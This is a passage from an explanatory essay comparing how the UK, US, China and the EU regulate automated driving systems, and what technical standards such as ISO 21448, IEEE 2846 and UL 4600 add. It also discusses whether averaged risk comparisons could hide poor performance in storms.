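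A comparison based on reactions can also miss bad judgement. A careful driver approaching a flooded underpass would stop or turn round, so braking quickly at the water's edge isn't the skill that matters. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal to allow comparisons based on behaviour as well as reference drivers. It also summarises later draft guidance under which manufacturers can combine approaches, with none preferred by default. This flexibility is useful for hazards as different as floods and cut-ins, but a company could choose the comparison that its system passes most easily.

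Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The transport secretary decides whether to authorise a vehicle and can later suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act is binding but sets no figures for weather, obstacles or other vehicles. In 2025 the government set a target of having the full system in operation in the second half of 2027.

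### The United States and China

The United States has no binding federal standard for how well an automated system must drive. According to Sidley, American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, while European authorities approve a vehicle before sale. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reviewed how 81 of these federal standards apply to unconventional designs, including automated vehicles. Other federal powers mostly apply after something has gone wrong. Federal law requires companies to recall vehicles with safety defects, and NHTSA sought to renew its crash-reporting rules in 2026.

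The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. In October the agency gave the UN's working group a paper with possible chapters on roadworks, remote assistance and safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The law firm Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its own regulations, although the text may influence what American regulators expect.

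A company needs a state permit to deploy driverless cars in California. Under rules dating from 2018, it must identify common conditions in which its cars can't operate reliably, such as snow, fog, black ice, wet roads and construction zones. It must also certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside their operational design domain. The Department of Motor Vehicles reviews the application and can restrict or suspend the permit. The rules are binding, but they rely mainly on what the company declares. The freeway incidents showed that declaring a limit doesn't help if the car fails to recognise that it has reached it.

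In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the country had been preparing a national regulation based on the UN draft but with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The session report doesn't describe those provisions or give a start date. Manufacturers in China must comply with mandatory national standards but generally don't have to follow recommended ones. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approves new vehicle models, so it would probably check compliance with a mandatory standard.

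### What the technical standards add

Technical standards give engineers methods for meeting such broad duties. They are normally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, a camera may work as designed and still miss a thin chain across a driveway. Engineers applying the standard look for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the known dangers and search for unknown ones.

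ISO 34502 helps testers organise the search for critical scenarios in automated driving on motorways and similar roads. It groups these scenarios by whether the difficulty lies in perception, traffic or vehicle control. Fog, a cut-in and an icy surface fall into different groups, and testers still have to combine them to represent a storm. The standard also uses the foreseeable-and-preventable test for determining which crashes a system should avoid.

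IEEE 2846 covers what a car may assume about other road users, a question that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to settle. For a given situation, it lists the assumptions a safety model must include, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but it doesn't set their values. One company could assume braking of 6 m/s² and another 8 m/s², and both would meet the standard even though their cars would keep different distances from the car in front.

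UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases. It gives developers and assessors a long list of topics to consider, including unusual road users, bad weather and maintenance, but doesn't set a crash rate that vehicles must meet. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation* describes a document that gives guidance on design, testing and safety after deployment.

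ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including training data, testing and monitoring. Schnitzer and colleagues argue that a neural network's intended behaviour can't be guaranteed in every situation because developers don't set its parameters directly. They recommend breaking a general concern such as "lack of robustness" into specific conditions with requirements that engineers can check. Their example is a driverless train in fog or heavy rain, but the approach would also work for a car on roads with different levels of grip.

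None of the laws described here sets a requirement specific to reinforcement learning, and these standards don't appear to either. A company can't escape a rule about results by changing its training method. But reinforcement learning raises particular questions, such as how heavily the reward penalizes a crash compared with a delay, which friction values the simulator used and whether the adversary kept learning. A thorough assessor could ask about these when reviewing the safety case, but the answers might never become public.

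### How strict the standard should be

The main argument for a bounded standard is that no moving vehicle can avoid every crash. Also, if automated cars are already safer than the drivers they replace, as IIHS's figures suggest for Waymo, a rule that keeps them off the road until they can handle every storm might cause more crashes than it prevents.

Those who want stricter rules can reply that a machine should be held to a higher standard than a human driver. An automated car can watch in every direction and react faster, so it can prevent some crashes that a person couldn't. Unlike a human driver's mistake, one fault can also affect a whole fleet on the same day.

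Others are more concerned about how authorities check compliance. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) welcomes the EU's requirement for anticipatory behaviour but objects that the tests don't explicitly assess it. It also considers an audit insufficient to show that a car can follow another country's traffic rules, and wants tests on that country's roads. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules a beginning rather than a final validation of the technology.

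The EU's definition of unreasonable risk could also allow a car that is much more dangerous than human drivers in storms, because it compares the "overall level of risk" with that of manually driven vehicles in comparable situations. In the earlier example, where 1% of miles were driven in storms, people crashed 12 times per million miles in storms and 4.08 times per million miles overall. An automated car that crashed twice per million miles in ordinary weather and 120 times in storms would average 3.18, so it would pass an overall comparison despite being ten times as dangerous as people in storms. It would fail if the authority read "comparable situations" as requiring a separate comparison for storms.

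Comparing performance separately in each important condition would keep the standard bounded without letting good results in fair weather offset poor results in bad weather. This seems the better reading of the standard for worst-case robustness, and a company could still exclude conditions that its cars can reliably recognise and avoid. However, the comparisons would require so much storm driving that authorities would have to rely on simulations and track tests for the rarest conditions.
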